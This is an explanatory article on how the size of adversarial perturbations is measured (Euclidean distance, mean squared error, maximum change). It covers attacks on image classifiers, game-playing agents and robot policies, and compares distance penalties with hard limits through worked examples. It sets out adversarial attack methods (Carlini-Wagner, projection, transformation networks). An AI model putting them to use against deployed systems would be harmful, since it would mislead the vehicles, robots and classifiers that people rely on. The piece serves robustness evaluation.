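# Mean squared error and Euclidean distance as measures of closeness for adversarial observations

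## What an adversarial observation is and how its distance from the original is measured

An adversarial observation is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system err. The system may make one decision at a time, like a classifier that names the animal in a photograph, or act over many steps, like a program that plays a video game or steers a robot arm. People who attack such systems, and people who test defences, usually keep the altered input close to the original, and they often measure closeness by the Euclidean distance or the closely related mean squared error. Claims of robustness then include a number. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence intended to resist "L2 attacks of norm no greater than 1.5", where the L2 norm of the alteration is the Euclidean distance between the two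 inputs. Anyone judging that claim needs to know what the 1.5 measures and what the defence's makers think a small value guarantees.

### Models, agents and perturbations

A trained model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes a list of numbers and returns an answer. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return one label from a fixed set. An agent takes observations and returns actions, and each action affects what it observes next. The rule that turns its observations into actions is called its policy and is usually a neural network.

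An observation is the list of numbers that the model or agent receives at one moment, and its dimension, n, is the length of that list. A 28 by 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit has n = 784. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) studies attacks on agents that play Atari games. Each observation was the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so n was 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224. A simulated walking robot may need only a few dozen joint angles and speeds.

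Here, x is the original observation and x′ is the altered one. The perturbation is d = x′ − x, subtracted value by value, so it is also a list of n numbers. These can be positive or negative, and many may be zero. Other letters are common for the same relationship. For example, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the input to the victim (the system under attack) as the state plus a perturbation.

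In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model an attacker that changes what the agent observes but not the true state of the world. They give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, a policy that doesn't account for the error may drive the car into a wall.

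### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given photograph and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the nearest valid image, by Euclidean distance, to which the network would give that label. They repeatedly found such images very close to the originals and hard to tell from them by eye. This contradicted their starting assumption that a tiny change to a photograph should not change a good classifier's answer, because it cannot change what the photograph shows.

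Researchers were studying how to fool classifiers before 2013. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complain that a growing number of papers date the field from 2014, and they point to work from 2004 in which a few well-chosen changes to a spam email tricked a linear filter and left the message readable. The US standards agency NIST (2025) goes back further in its taxonomy of attacks, to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. It also credits Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) with finding the modern method, which searches for the altered input by optimisation, in the same year as Szegedy's group and independently of it. They worked on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*.

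Research on images brought a strong preference for small changes. Serban and colleagues remark that in the older spam literature an attacker could modify every character of an email, but in the later literature perhaps only a few.

In early 2017, Huang and colleagues and, independently, Kos and Song, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, applied an attack designed for image classifiers to the screen images of game-playing agents. They kept that attack's cap on the size of the perturbation. Attacks on observations still usually stay within a fixed distance of the original, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise characterises an adversarial example by its very small distance from the original input. *Capability and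 Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) uses the same original-plus-perturbation form for robot policies that take a camera image and a written instruction and return a movement.

### Five measures of one perturbation

Suppose an observation has four numbers, (0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4), and an attacker turns it into (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6). The perturbation is d = (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.2).

Squaring each entry and adding the results gives the squared error sum, 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. Squaring removes the signs and gives larger changes disproportionate weight, so a change of 0.2 contributes four times as much as a change of 0.1. The square root of the sum is the Euclidean distance, here 0.3. This extends Pythagoras's theorem from two dimensions to n.

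The mean squared error (MSE) is the sum of squared errors divided by n, here 0.09 / 4 = 0.0225. Its square root, the root mean square (RMS) change, is 0.15, which also equals the Euclidean distance divided by √n, 0.3 / 2. The maximum change, or L-infinity norm, is the largest absolute change to any single value. Here it is 0.2, which two of the entries reach, and the two smaller entries do not affect it.

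Two more perturbations of the same four-number observation show what these figures leave out.

| Measure | How to compute it | (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0.2) | (0.3, 0, 0, 0) | (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error sum | d₁² + … + dₙ² | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Euclidean distance | √(squared error sum) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MSE | squared error sum / n | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| RMS change | √MSE | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
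| Maximum change | largest absolute entry | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The large change to a single value and the modest change to every value score the same on the first four measures and differ only in maximum change. The maximum change is never smaller than the RMS change or larger than the Euclidean distance. It equals the RMS change when all entries are equally large, and the Euclidean distance when only one entry differs from zero. None of the five measures depends on where in the list a change falls, so moving the 0.3 from the first value to the third would leave every figure in its column the same. In an image, such a move could shift a mark from the sky to somebody's face.

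As long as n stays fixed, the four square-based measures rank any two perturbations the same way, and each can be calculated from any other. But their values give very different impressions of a change's size. MSE looks small because it is in squared units. On values that run from 0 to 1, an RMS change of 15 per cent of the range gives an MSE of 0.0225, which is easy to misread as a change of about two per cent.

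Both measures also depend on the scale of the values, so a reported distance means little without their range. If the same four numbers were pixels on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the Euclidean distance would be 76.5 instead of 0.3, and the MSE would be about 1,463 instead of 0.0225.

The names of these measures can also mislead. The "distortion" that Szegedy and colleagues report is the RMS change. Huang and colleagues describe one of their limits as an L2 limit of size ε, but they define it so that the Euclidean distance may reach ε√n, which makes ε a cap on the RMS change. With 28,224 values per observation, this allows a Euclidean distance 168 times as large as ε. Some authors instead count the values that changed (the L0 distance, which is 3 for the first perturbation in the table) or add up the absolute changes (the L1 norm, which is 0.5 for the same perturbation).

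An attacker can treat any of these quantities as a penalty to balance against success, or set an upper limit on it for the perturbation. Either way, the choice of penalty weight or limit needs a justification that the formula does not provide.

### What closeness is supposed to stand for

Not every definition of an adversarial observation requires it to be close to the original. NIST describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample, for instance by some distance metric. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a wider definition, which includes any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, however far it is from any ordinary input. Under that definition, closeness is an extra condition that needs a justification. The literature offers at least four justifications, often without distinguishing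 them, perhaps because all four can apply to a small enough change to a photograph.

The most familiar reason for limiting the size of a perturbation is that a person should see no difference. Huang and colleagues say the limits are meant to make the perturbation less noticeable to a human observer. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether an observer notices depends on how long they have to decide and whether they have any motive to look for differences, neither of which the distance d measures.

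A separate claim is that the altered observation has the same correct answer as the original. If the attacker has repainted the panda as a bear, a classifier that answers "bear" has made no error. Carlini and colleagues give this as the rationale for the standard definition, which assumes that small changes do not alter the true class.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many digital images store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should therefore not change its answer if every entry of the perturbation is smaller than that. They also attack handwritten digits with changes of 0.25 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They justify these larger changes by noting that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.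 A reader can notice a change of that size and still recognize the digit, so the correct answer stays the same.

A single cap on perturbation size may also allow harmful changes or exclude harmless ones. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes two perturbations of the same picture, one that preserves the true label and one that changes it. Under the maximum-change norm, a cap large enough to include the harmless perturbation also includes the label-changing one, and a smaller cap excludes both.

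If an attacker changes only an agent's observation, the true state stays the same, and so does the best action in that state, however large the perturbation is. But a large perturbation can leave the agent unable to work out that action. This seems to be why Zhang and colleagues restrict the attacker to "neighboring" states, so that the observation remains meaningful though inaccurate.

A detector rarely has the original observation, so it checks whether the altered one fits some record of normal data. Closeness to the original therefore doesn't show that the altered observation would escape detection, since it can be near the original and still be unusual, or far from it and ordinary. Biggio and colleagues used separate terms in their formulas for distance from the original sample and resemblance to known legitimate samples.

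Finally, closeness may describe what the attacker could physically do. Biggio and colleagues say that the distance should reflect the effort or cost of the manipulation, and that the right choice depends on the application. A spammer can change only so many words before the message stops making sense, so the number of changed words is a natural measure. In malicious PDF files, an attacker can feasibly add content but not remove it, and no symmetric distance captures that difference. For sensors, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the bounds of measurement error. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that Euclidean-style caps reflect the limits on many real attackers. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate. When they wrote, Gilmer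 and colleagues had found no compelling real case in which an attacker needed a change that was indistinguishable from the original.

Each of these four claims requires a different kind of evidence: tests with human observers, a check of the true label or best action, a detector's error rates, and an account of the attacker's access and tools. A distance is at best a proxy for each claim, and one that is a good proxy for one claim may be a poor proxy for the others.

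Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits are "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but still defend them. They think a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though passing the bounded test doesn't show that it would withstand them. That seems right, and it means a judge learns more from a failure at a small distance than from a pass.

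### Two senses of stealth

"Stealthy" is similarly ambiguous, and more so once the victim acts over time. Perceptual stealth means that a person looking at the input notices nothing. Gilmer and colleagues separate a strict version, in which the altered input is indistinguishable from the original, from a loose one, in which it only has to look like a real input to someone who has never seen the original. The loose version is usually the one that matters for a guard watching a camera feed. Perceptual stealth hardly applies when the observation is a list of joint angles that no person ever looks at.

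Behavioural stealth means that the whole run of observations, together with the agent's conduct, looks normal. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) centres on a victim that tests its entire history of observations and actions for signs of an attacker. A run can show things that no single observation can, such as whether a ball moves smoothly from one frame to the next. It also includes the consequences of an attack, because an altered observation leads to a different action, which leads to a different true state. Later observations can then look strange even if the attacker never alters them. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), a study of robot policies, examines whether an attack's effect persists after the visual perturbation has gone.

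An attack can have one kind of stealth without the other. Pixel changes too faint to see might make a game-playing agent miss every ball, and a spectator who knows how well it normally plays would soon suspect something. Conversely, a GPS feed could drift one metre further from the truth every second. After ten minutes the coordinates would be 600 metres off, a large error by any of the five measures, but the record could still look like an ordinary drive along a different street.

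## Distance as a penalty in the loss and distance as a hard limit

An attacker who looks for an adversarial observation usually gives an optimiser a loss, a single number that the optimiser lowers step by step by adjusting the perturbation d. Part of this number is the attack term, which is low when the victim errs in the way the attacker wants. Nothing in the attack term favours staying near the original, so closeness has to enter some other way. One option is a distance penalty:

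minimise attack term(x + d) + w × distance(d)

Here w is the penalty weight. The other option is a hard limit:

minimise attack term(x + d), subject to distance(d) ≤ ε

In both versions x + d must also remain a valid observation, for instance with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Most robustness claims use a hard limit on distance. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) report in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that their digit classifier kept 87.2% accuracy when attacks could move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.5, against 67.3% for an earlier defence. The limit has the same units as the distance, so anyone can check whether an altered image stays within it. A penalty weight sets the trade-off between distance and the rest of the loss, which is a different kind of quantity, and the resulting distance depends on the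 victim and the input.

### One example by hand

Near the original observation, the attack term is approximately linear. Let g be the list of n numbers that gives how fast the attack term falls as each value of the observation rises. A small perturbation d then changes the attack term by about −g·d, where g·d = g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ. For example, if the observation has two values and g = (3, 4), the length of g is √(9 + 16) = 5.

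With a penalty on the squared error sum, the loss is −g·d + w(d₁² + d₂²). Its slope along the first value is −3 + 2wd₁, which reaches zero at d₁ = 3/(2w), and along the second value it reaches zero at d₂ = 4/(2w). In general, d = g/(2w). At w = 10 the perturbation is (0.15, 0.2), a Euclidean distance of 0.25, and halving the weight doubles the distance. No finite weight brings the perturbation all the way to zero. (An MSE penalty divides the sum by n, so the same w then counts n times less.)

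If the penalty is w times the Euclidean distance instead of its square, the best direction is still along g. Moving a distance t that way lowers the attack term by 5t and adds a penalty of wt, so the loss is (w − 5)t, which is linear in t. If w is above 5, the best t is zero and the observation stays unchanged. If w is below 5, the loss keeps falling as t grows and has no minimum. If w is exactly 5, every distance gives the same loss.

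The gradients explain the difference. The squared penalty has gradient 2wd, which is zero at the original and grows with distance. The penalty for a small first step is therefore close to zero, and at some distance the penalty's gradient balances the constant g. The gradient of the unsquared penalty has length w everywhere except at the original, where it is undefined. If g is shorter than w, the observation stays at the original, and if g is longer, the penalty doesn't stop the observation at any distance.

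The table adds a second observation, to which the victim is three times as sensitive.

| Rule | Distance moved if g = (3, 4) | Distance moved if g = (9, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, w = 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Squared penalty, w = 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsquared penalty, w = 10 | 0 | unbounded |
| Unsquared penalty, w = 4 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Hard limit, ε = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In a real network, the slope changes as d grows, and pixel values reach the ends of their range. "Unbounded" then means that something other than the penalty limits the change.

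### A separate weight for every input

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the nearest image with a chosen wrong label, which meant minimising distance subject to a constraint on the label. Optimisers handle such a constraint badly, so the researchers replaced it with a loss that falls as the network comes to favour that label, and minimised c|r| + loss, where r is the perturbation. They used a line search, solving this repeatedly for different values of c. Their paper says they looked for the smallest c that works, but a smaller c penalises distance less and so lets the image move further. They presumably meant the c that gives the nearest successful image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) restates the method that way, and also squares the distance, which Szegedy and colleagues did not.

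Carlini and Wagner's own attack minimises distance + c × attack term, so the constant multiplies the attack term instead of the distance. A large c therefore makes closeness count for less, and w in the notation above corresponds to 1/c. Readers who compare weights across papers have to check which term each weight multiplies.

Their attack term is the gap between the highest rival label's score and the target label's score, measured before the network turns scores into probabilities. It drops to zero once the target label scores highest. For the Euclidean version of the attack, they square the distance. They run 20 rounds of binary search per image to find the smallest c at which the attack fools the network, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each round. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but these larger values moved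 the image further than necessary.

To see why, suppose the label flips once g·d reaches 1, with g = (3, 4) as before. The nearest such point lies at distance 1/5 = 0.2. Minimising the squared distance plus c times the shortfall, 1 − g·d, gives d = cg/2 until c reaches 0.08. For every larger c the distance stays at exactly 0.2, because the attack term is already zero and cannot fall further. A large c therefore leaves the true minimum unchanged, but it can stop the search from finding it. Carlini and Wagner found that with a large c the first steps follow whichever direction lowers the attack term fastest, ignore the distance, and lead to a worse solution. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best achieved with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

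The choice of attack term matters too. Carlini and Wagner compared seven, and the worst gave results about three times poorer than the best. Some are nearly flat at the original image and steep near the point of success. For one, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image, so a constant big enough to start the search is far too big by the end. Carlini and Wagner show that the optimiser makes no first move unless 1/c is smaller than the length of the gradient. This all-or-nothing threshold comes from the unsquared penalty. With a squared distance, any positive c produces some first move, though perhaps a tiny one.

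Software libraries have to limit this search over c. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) stops searching once c passes an upper bound, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions that users can speed up the attack by fixing c. Both shortcuts can make the victim look more robust than it is, because the attack may fail with the values of c it tried even when a close adversarial observation exists.

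Fixing c looks especially risky because the best value varies widely between images. Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same collection of digits and found that the best constant for each image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Attacks on networks trained on adversarial images often needed higher values than attacks on ordinary networks, so a constant that suits an undefended network may be too small for a defended one.

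### Staying inside a limit by projection

Rony and colleagues point out that finding the most damaging perturbation within a fixed region is easier than finding the nearest successful one. The limit depends only on d, so the attacker can enforce it with arithmetic, without querying the victim.

All observations within Euclidean distance ε of the original form a ball around it. The optimiser takes a step that lowers the attack term and then computes the length of the new perturbation d. If the length exceeds ε, the optimiser multiplies every entry of d by ε divided by that length. With ε = 0.25, a perturbation of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes (0.15, 0.2). This gives the nearest point in the ball and keeps the direction of the change. With a limit on the maximum change, the projection cuts each entry back separately and so can alter the direction. The optimiser then clips the observation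 to its valid range. Clipping cannot push the perturbation over the limit, because the original was inside the range and each clipped value moves closer to its original value.

Rony and colleagues' attack projects onto the surface of the ball by rescaling d at every step, upwards if necessary. The radius shrinks by a small factor for the next step if the current image fools the network and grows if it does not, so the attack needs no penalty weight. On 1,000 photographs, it took under ten minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours and found comparably small distances.

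A network's design can also enforce a hard limit. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to generate perturbations for an agent's observations and gave its output the form ε·tanh(·). The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so no value in the observation can change by more than ε, whatever the network has learned.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

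Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, also used a network to alter inputs, but they kept its output close to the original with a penalty in the loss. Their network, the ATN, takes an image and returns an adversarial version of it. Once trained, the ATN needs only one pass for each new image and no further access to the victim.

Training minimises a two-part loss, summed over all the training images:

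Σ [ β × L_X(altered image, original) + L_Y(victim's output on the altered image, victim's output on the original) ]

L_X measures closeness, and β is its penalty weight. Baluja and Fischer say that L_X would ideally correspond closely to human perception, but that "for simplicity, L2 is sufficient." This is a judgement about what makes training work rather than a finding about human sight.

L_Y, the attack term, is the L2 distance between the victim's output on the altered image and an edited copy of its output on the original image. To make this copy, Baluja and Fischer raise the target label to 1.5 times the previous highest value and rescale the list so that it is again a set of probabilities. If a picture of a 3 should pass for a 7, the victim should still rank 3 second. L_Y provides part of the pressure towards small changes, because an ATN that had to make the victim fully certain of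 the target label might distort the image more than necessary. The victim's weights stay frozen, and training needs no correct labels.

The experiments on handwritten digits covered three ATN designs and three weights, with ten networks for each combination, one per target digit. The figures are the average share of images that the victim classified as the target digit.

| Design of the ATN | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
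|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, fully connected output | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional and deconvolutional | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

The digits became less faithful to the originals as β fell. The pictures for the strictest setting have one empty space, because no 0 could be altered to be classified as a 1 at that weight. The success rates are reported without distances, so readers can see how much success fell as β rose, but not how much closer the digits came to the originals.

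The attacks depended heavily on the classifier they were trained against. An ATN that fooled its own target 82.5% of the time fooled four other digit classifiers only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time, including one with the same architecture. Training an ATN against three classifiers at once improved transfer. Lowering the weight on the distance penalty, β, from 0.010 to 0.005 raised success against all three training targets but reduced it against the two classifiers not used in training, from 37.9% to 34.7% and from 70.2% to 64.1%. The weaker penalty seems to have let the ATN exploit the training targets more fully in ways that did not transfer.

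The effect of a distance penalty depends on which image the distance is measured from. In another experiment, Baluja and Fischer ran 1,000 digits through each of the ten ATNs separately, and all ten attacks worked for 283 of them. They then chained the networks, so that each received the image the previous one had altered. All ten steps worked for 741 images, but by the ninth step most images were badly degraded and usually unrecognisable. Each network had been trained to keep its output close to its own input, which after the first step was no longer the original digit.

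They also attacked a classifier of photographs, with 20 ATNs that covered five designs and four target labels. They chose the weight, 0.01, with a grid search of short training runs that used only the label "volcano", then applied it to "zebra", "binoculars" and "soccer ball". The resulting images looked quite different, even though the L2 penalty was the same. ATNs that output only a perturbation preserved most of the photograph and put large changes along its edges or in its corners, while ATNs that redrew the whole image spread their changes widely. The redrawing networks could not reproduce sharp edges exactly, so they would have made some error there anyway. Baluja and Fischer suggest that this made the edges a convenient place for adversarial changes.

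### An average is not a limit on each observation

The ATN's penalty applies to a sum over the training data, and that sum can be small even when some individual terms are large. Suppose 99 altered observations each have a squared error sum of 0.01 and the hundredth has 4. The average is 0.0499, so the penalty is the same as if all hundred had 0.0499. But in the first case one observation lies at a Euclidean distance of 2 from its original, while in the second every observation is about 0.22 away.

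Training on a sum tends to produce such outliers, because it moves observations furthest where a given distance has the most effect. In the worked example, the same weight moved the more sensitive observation three times as far as the other.

The average still puts a loose limit on the number of outliers. At most one observation in 100 can have a squared error sum at least 100 times the average, which means a Euclidean distance at least ten times the square root of that average. This limit holds only for the data used to compute the average. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, note that even a constraint that a model satisfies on its training data may fail on new data, and that penalties need not generalise any better. Projection or a final tanh layer is safer in this respect because it enforces the limit on every input separately.

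Baluja and Fischer seem to have noticed the problem. When they propose training more robust classifiers on ATN images, they add a filter that accepts an image only if its own closeness loss is below a threshold.

Later work that adopted the ATN loss also reported closeness as an average. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, 2019) applied the loss to 42 datasets of sensor readings, heart recordings and similar signals. The paper tested five weights, from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵, and reported one MSE per dataset. In one set of attacks, the MSE was 0.049 for a collection of heart recordings and 0.273 for the Plane dataset, which correspond to RMS changes of about 0.22 and 0.52. These figures don't show how much farther than average the worst signal in each dataset was from its original.

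Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty of this kind to an attack on game-playing agents, using the sum of absolute changes where Baluja and Fischer used L2. With agents, the average is taken over the states that the agent visits, so if a critical moment is rare, a wildly altered observation at that moment would barely raise the average. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) instead averages the attack term over the dataset and puts a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. It computes a single perturbation to apply to every camera image that a surgical robot's policy receives. The perturbation stays within the limit on every image, though the attack may fail on some of them.

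Someone judging a penalised attack should therefore ask for the largest distance, or at least a high percentile, alongside the mean.

### When a weight can replace a limit

The two versions always agree in one direction: a perturbation that globally minimises the penalised loss is also a best attack under a hard limit equal to its own distance. Suppose d globally minimises the attack term plus w times the distance, and lies at distance r. Any perturbation at distance r or less with a lower attack term would also have a lower total, which is impossible, so d is a best attack under the limit r. However, r is known only after the minimisation.

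Finding the weight that matches a given limit is harder. Ramirez and colleagues give the standard result for convex functions, where the straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. If the attack term and the distance are both convex, then under mild conditions there is a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, at which the solution to the limited problem also minimises the penalised loss. In the worked example with the squared penalty, this weight is the length of g divided by 2ε, which is 10 for g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.25, as the table shows. With the unsquared penalty the matching weight is 5, but every distance then ties for the lowest loss, so the solution to the limited problem is only one of many minimisers.

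Neural networks are not convex, so there may be no penalty weight that gives the same answer as a hard limit. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. If a penalty c·sin x replaces the limit, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice what the limit allows. Any c above 1 gives x = 0, which uses none of the allowance. The penalised curve bulges upwards between its ends, so its lowest point is always at an end. An attack term that is almost flat near the original observation and steep further out can behave in the same way. As the weight rises, the best perturbation then jumps from large to zero without passing through the sizes in between.

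Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses but gives only an approximation for networks. Carlini and Wagner claim that, for some c, their penalised problem and the original one share a solution. This claim is easier to defend than it first appears, because the attack term they settled on is positive only when the attack falls short of success, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. That defence applies to the requirement that the network err, but not to a fixed penalty used in place of a limit on distance, as in an ATN.

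Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take a lot of work. In an experiment unrelated to attacks, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached the target with 15 of the same 20 values used as its step size. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search would probably have found a weight that works.

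They recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements, partly for accountability. Relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the problem, but lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. The same distinction applies to adversarial observations. A penalty suits an attacker who would merely like to stay close, but a test that must stay within a sensor's measurement error needs a constraint, because a penalty weight cannot set a hard limit.

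### Weights and limits in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on image models often keep the two-part loss but replace the plain squared distance. *IDATA* (2026) adds a weighted LPIPS term, a distance that a trained network computes to approximate visual similarity. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) balances an attack term against a closeness term and recommends a weight of 2, which gave a good balance between success and similarity in trials. A larger weight in that paper puts less emphasis on closeness, and an infinite weight removes the closeness term. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses a different regularisation value for each of seven attacks, from 0.25 to 3.9. It selects each value for the best imperceptibility scores on its 1,000 evaluation images, so those scores are probably somewhat better than they would be on new images.

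Attacks on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, can also use a squared distance to measure something other than closeness to the original image. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, describe an attack that maximises the squared Euclidean distance between the robot's correct action and the action it takes. The attacker places a printed-looking patch in the scene, and no term keeps the whole image close to the original. Wang and colleagues propose a defence that compares the robot's apparent position in the image with the position given by its joint sensors. They tested it against one attack designed to preserve the visual features associated with the robot and another designed to keep the mismatch between the two positions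 small. Pursuing either aim made the attack less effective.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, disrupt two robot policies with a small patterned ball in the workspace. Their loss has four weighted terms: 0.45 for making the task fail, 0.30 for pushing the arm off its path, 0.20 for making it shake, and 0.05 for regularisation. They chose the weights by experiment and gave regularisation the smallest because it only has to maintain the necessary physical constraints. The regularisation term limits the strongest colour value and favours smooth patterns. It contains no L2 distance and does not compare the camera image with an unaltered one, so it does not measure how much the image has changed.

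Other attacks on agents and robots do not use a distance penalty. *SEBA* (2025) trains a second network to tell altered game screens from clean ones, penalises perturbations that this network can recognise, and bounds the pixel changes. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) sets a maximum change of 4/255 per pixel value. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also sets a maximum change, which it applies to the raw readings before the victim rescales them. Its limits therefore differ between environments, and two robots' robustness cannot be ranked by comparing their values of ε.

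## How the number of dimensions changes what a distance means

Suppose an observation consists of four sensor values, each between 0 and 1, and an attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of 0.2. If the attacker changes all four values equally, each can change by 0.2 / √4 = 0.1, a tenth of the range. The Atari observations that Huang and colleagues attacked have 28,224 values, so the same distance spread equally allows a change of 0.2 / √28,224, or about 0.0012 per value. That is about 0.3 of a grey level on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

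The table gives the conversions in both directions, for values between 0 and 1.

| Observation | n | √n | RMS change at distance 0.2 | MSE at distance 0.2 | Distance at RMS change 0.1 | Squared error sum at RMS change 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sensor values | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 28 by 28 digit | 784 | 28 | 0.0071 | 0.000051 | 2.8 | 7.84 |
| One 84 by 84 frame | 7,056 | 84 | 0.0024 | 0.0000057 | 8.4 | 70.56 |
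| Four 84 by 84 frames | 28,224 | 168 | 0.0012 | 0.0000014 | 16.8 | 282.24 |

An attacker can concentrate the change in a few values instead of spreading it evenly. A Euclidean limit of 0.2 allows a change of up to 0.2 to any one value, whatever n is. A limit of 0.1 on the RMS change allows larger concentrated changes as n grows. With four sensors, it allows a single value to change by 0.2, but with four Atari frames, it allows the squared changes to add up to 282, enough to turn 282 black pixels white.

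Both measures can mislead when observations differ in size. If an engineer doubles the number of sensors on a robot and the attacker leaves the new ones alone, the MSE halves even though the attack is no weaker, while the Euclidean distance stays the same. If the engineer doubles a camera's resolution in both directions, so that four identical pixels replace each old one, the Euclidean distance doubles even though the picture looks the same, while the MSE doesn't change. The Euclidean distance is therefore the safer choice for comparisons across added sensors, and the RMS change (the square root of the MSE) is safer for comparisons across resolutions. Neither seems very useful for comparing a walking robot with a video game. A tiny change per value can also have a large effect, because a network can add up thousands of them.

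### Why the penalty weight depends on n

Replacing the sum of squared errors with the MSE divides the penalty's slope along each value by n, from 2wdᵢ to 2wdᵢ/n. The attack term's slope stays the same, so the attacker has to multiply the weight w by n to restore the balance between the two terms.

In the earlier example, with two values and g = (3, 4), a weight of 10 on the squared error sum moved the observation by 0.25. The same weight on the MSE moves it by 0.5, and a weight of 20 brings it back to 0.25. The difference is much larger for the Atari input, where a weight of 10 on the sum corresponds to a weight of 282,240 on the mean. An attacker who switched from sum to mean and left the weight at 10 would have almost no penalty, and only the valid range of the pixels would limit the perturbation.

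The opposite mistake, applying a weight that worked with the mean to the sum, is more worrying for a robustness claim. It makes the penalty 28,224 times as strong, so the perturbed observation barely differs from the original, the attack fails, and the victim looks robust. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust step sizes automatically, do not correct this because they rescale the combined gradient of the two terms without changing the proportion between them.

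With an unsquared penalty, where the RMS change replaces the Euclidean distance, the factor is only √n, or 168 for the Atari input.

Multiplying the weight by n gives exactly the same loss when only the formula changes, not the observation. It is less reliable for adapting a weight from a small observation to a large one, because the victim's sensitivity g usually changes too. An attacker who wants a particular distance will probably have to search for the weight again.

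### "Sum" and "mean" in software

In PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, the squared-error loss has three settings. "Mean" divides the sum of the squared differences by the number of elements, "sum" skips the division, and "none" returns the squared differences separately. The reference page for *torch.nn.functional.mse_loss* gives "mean" as the default. PyTorch's description of the loss puts "squared L2 norm" in brackets after "mean squared error", although the two differ by a factor of n. Older programs may use two outdated options, size_average and reduce, which override the newer setting, so code that specifies "mean" can still return a sum.

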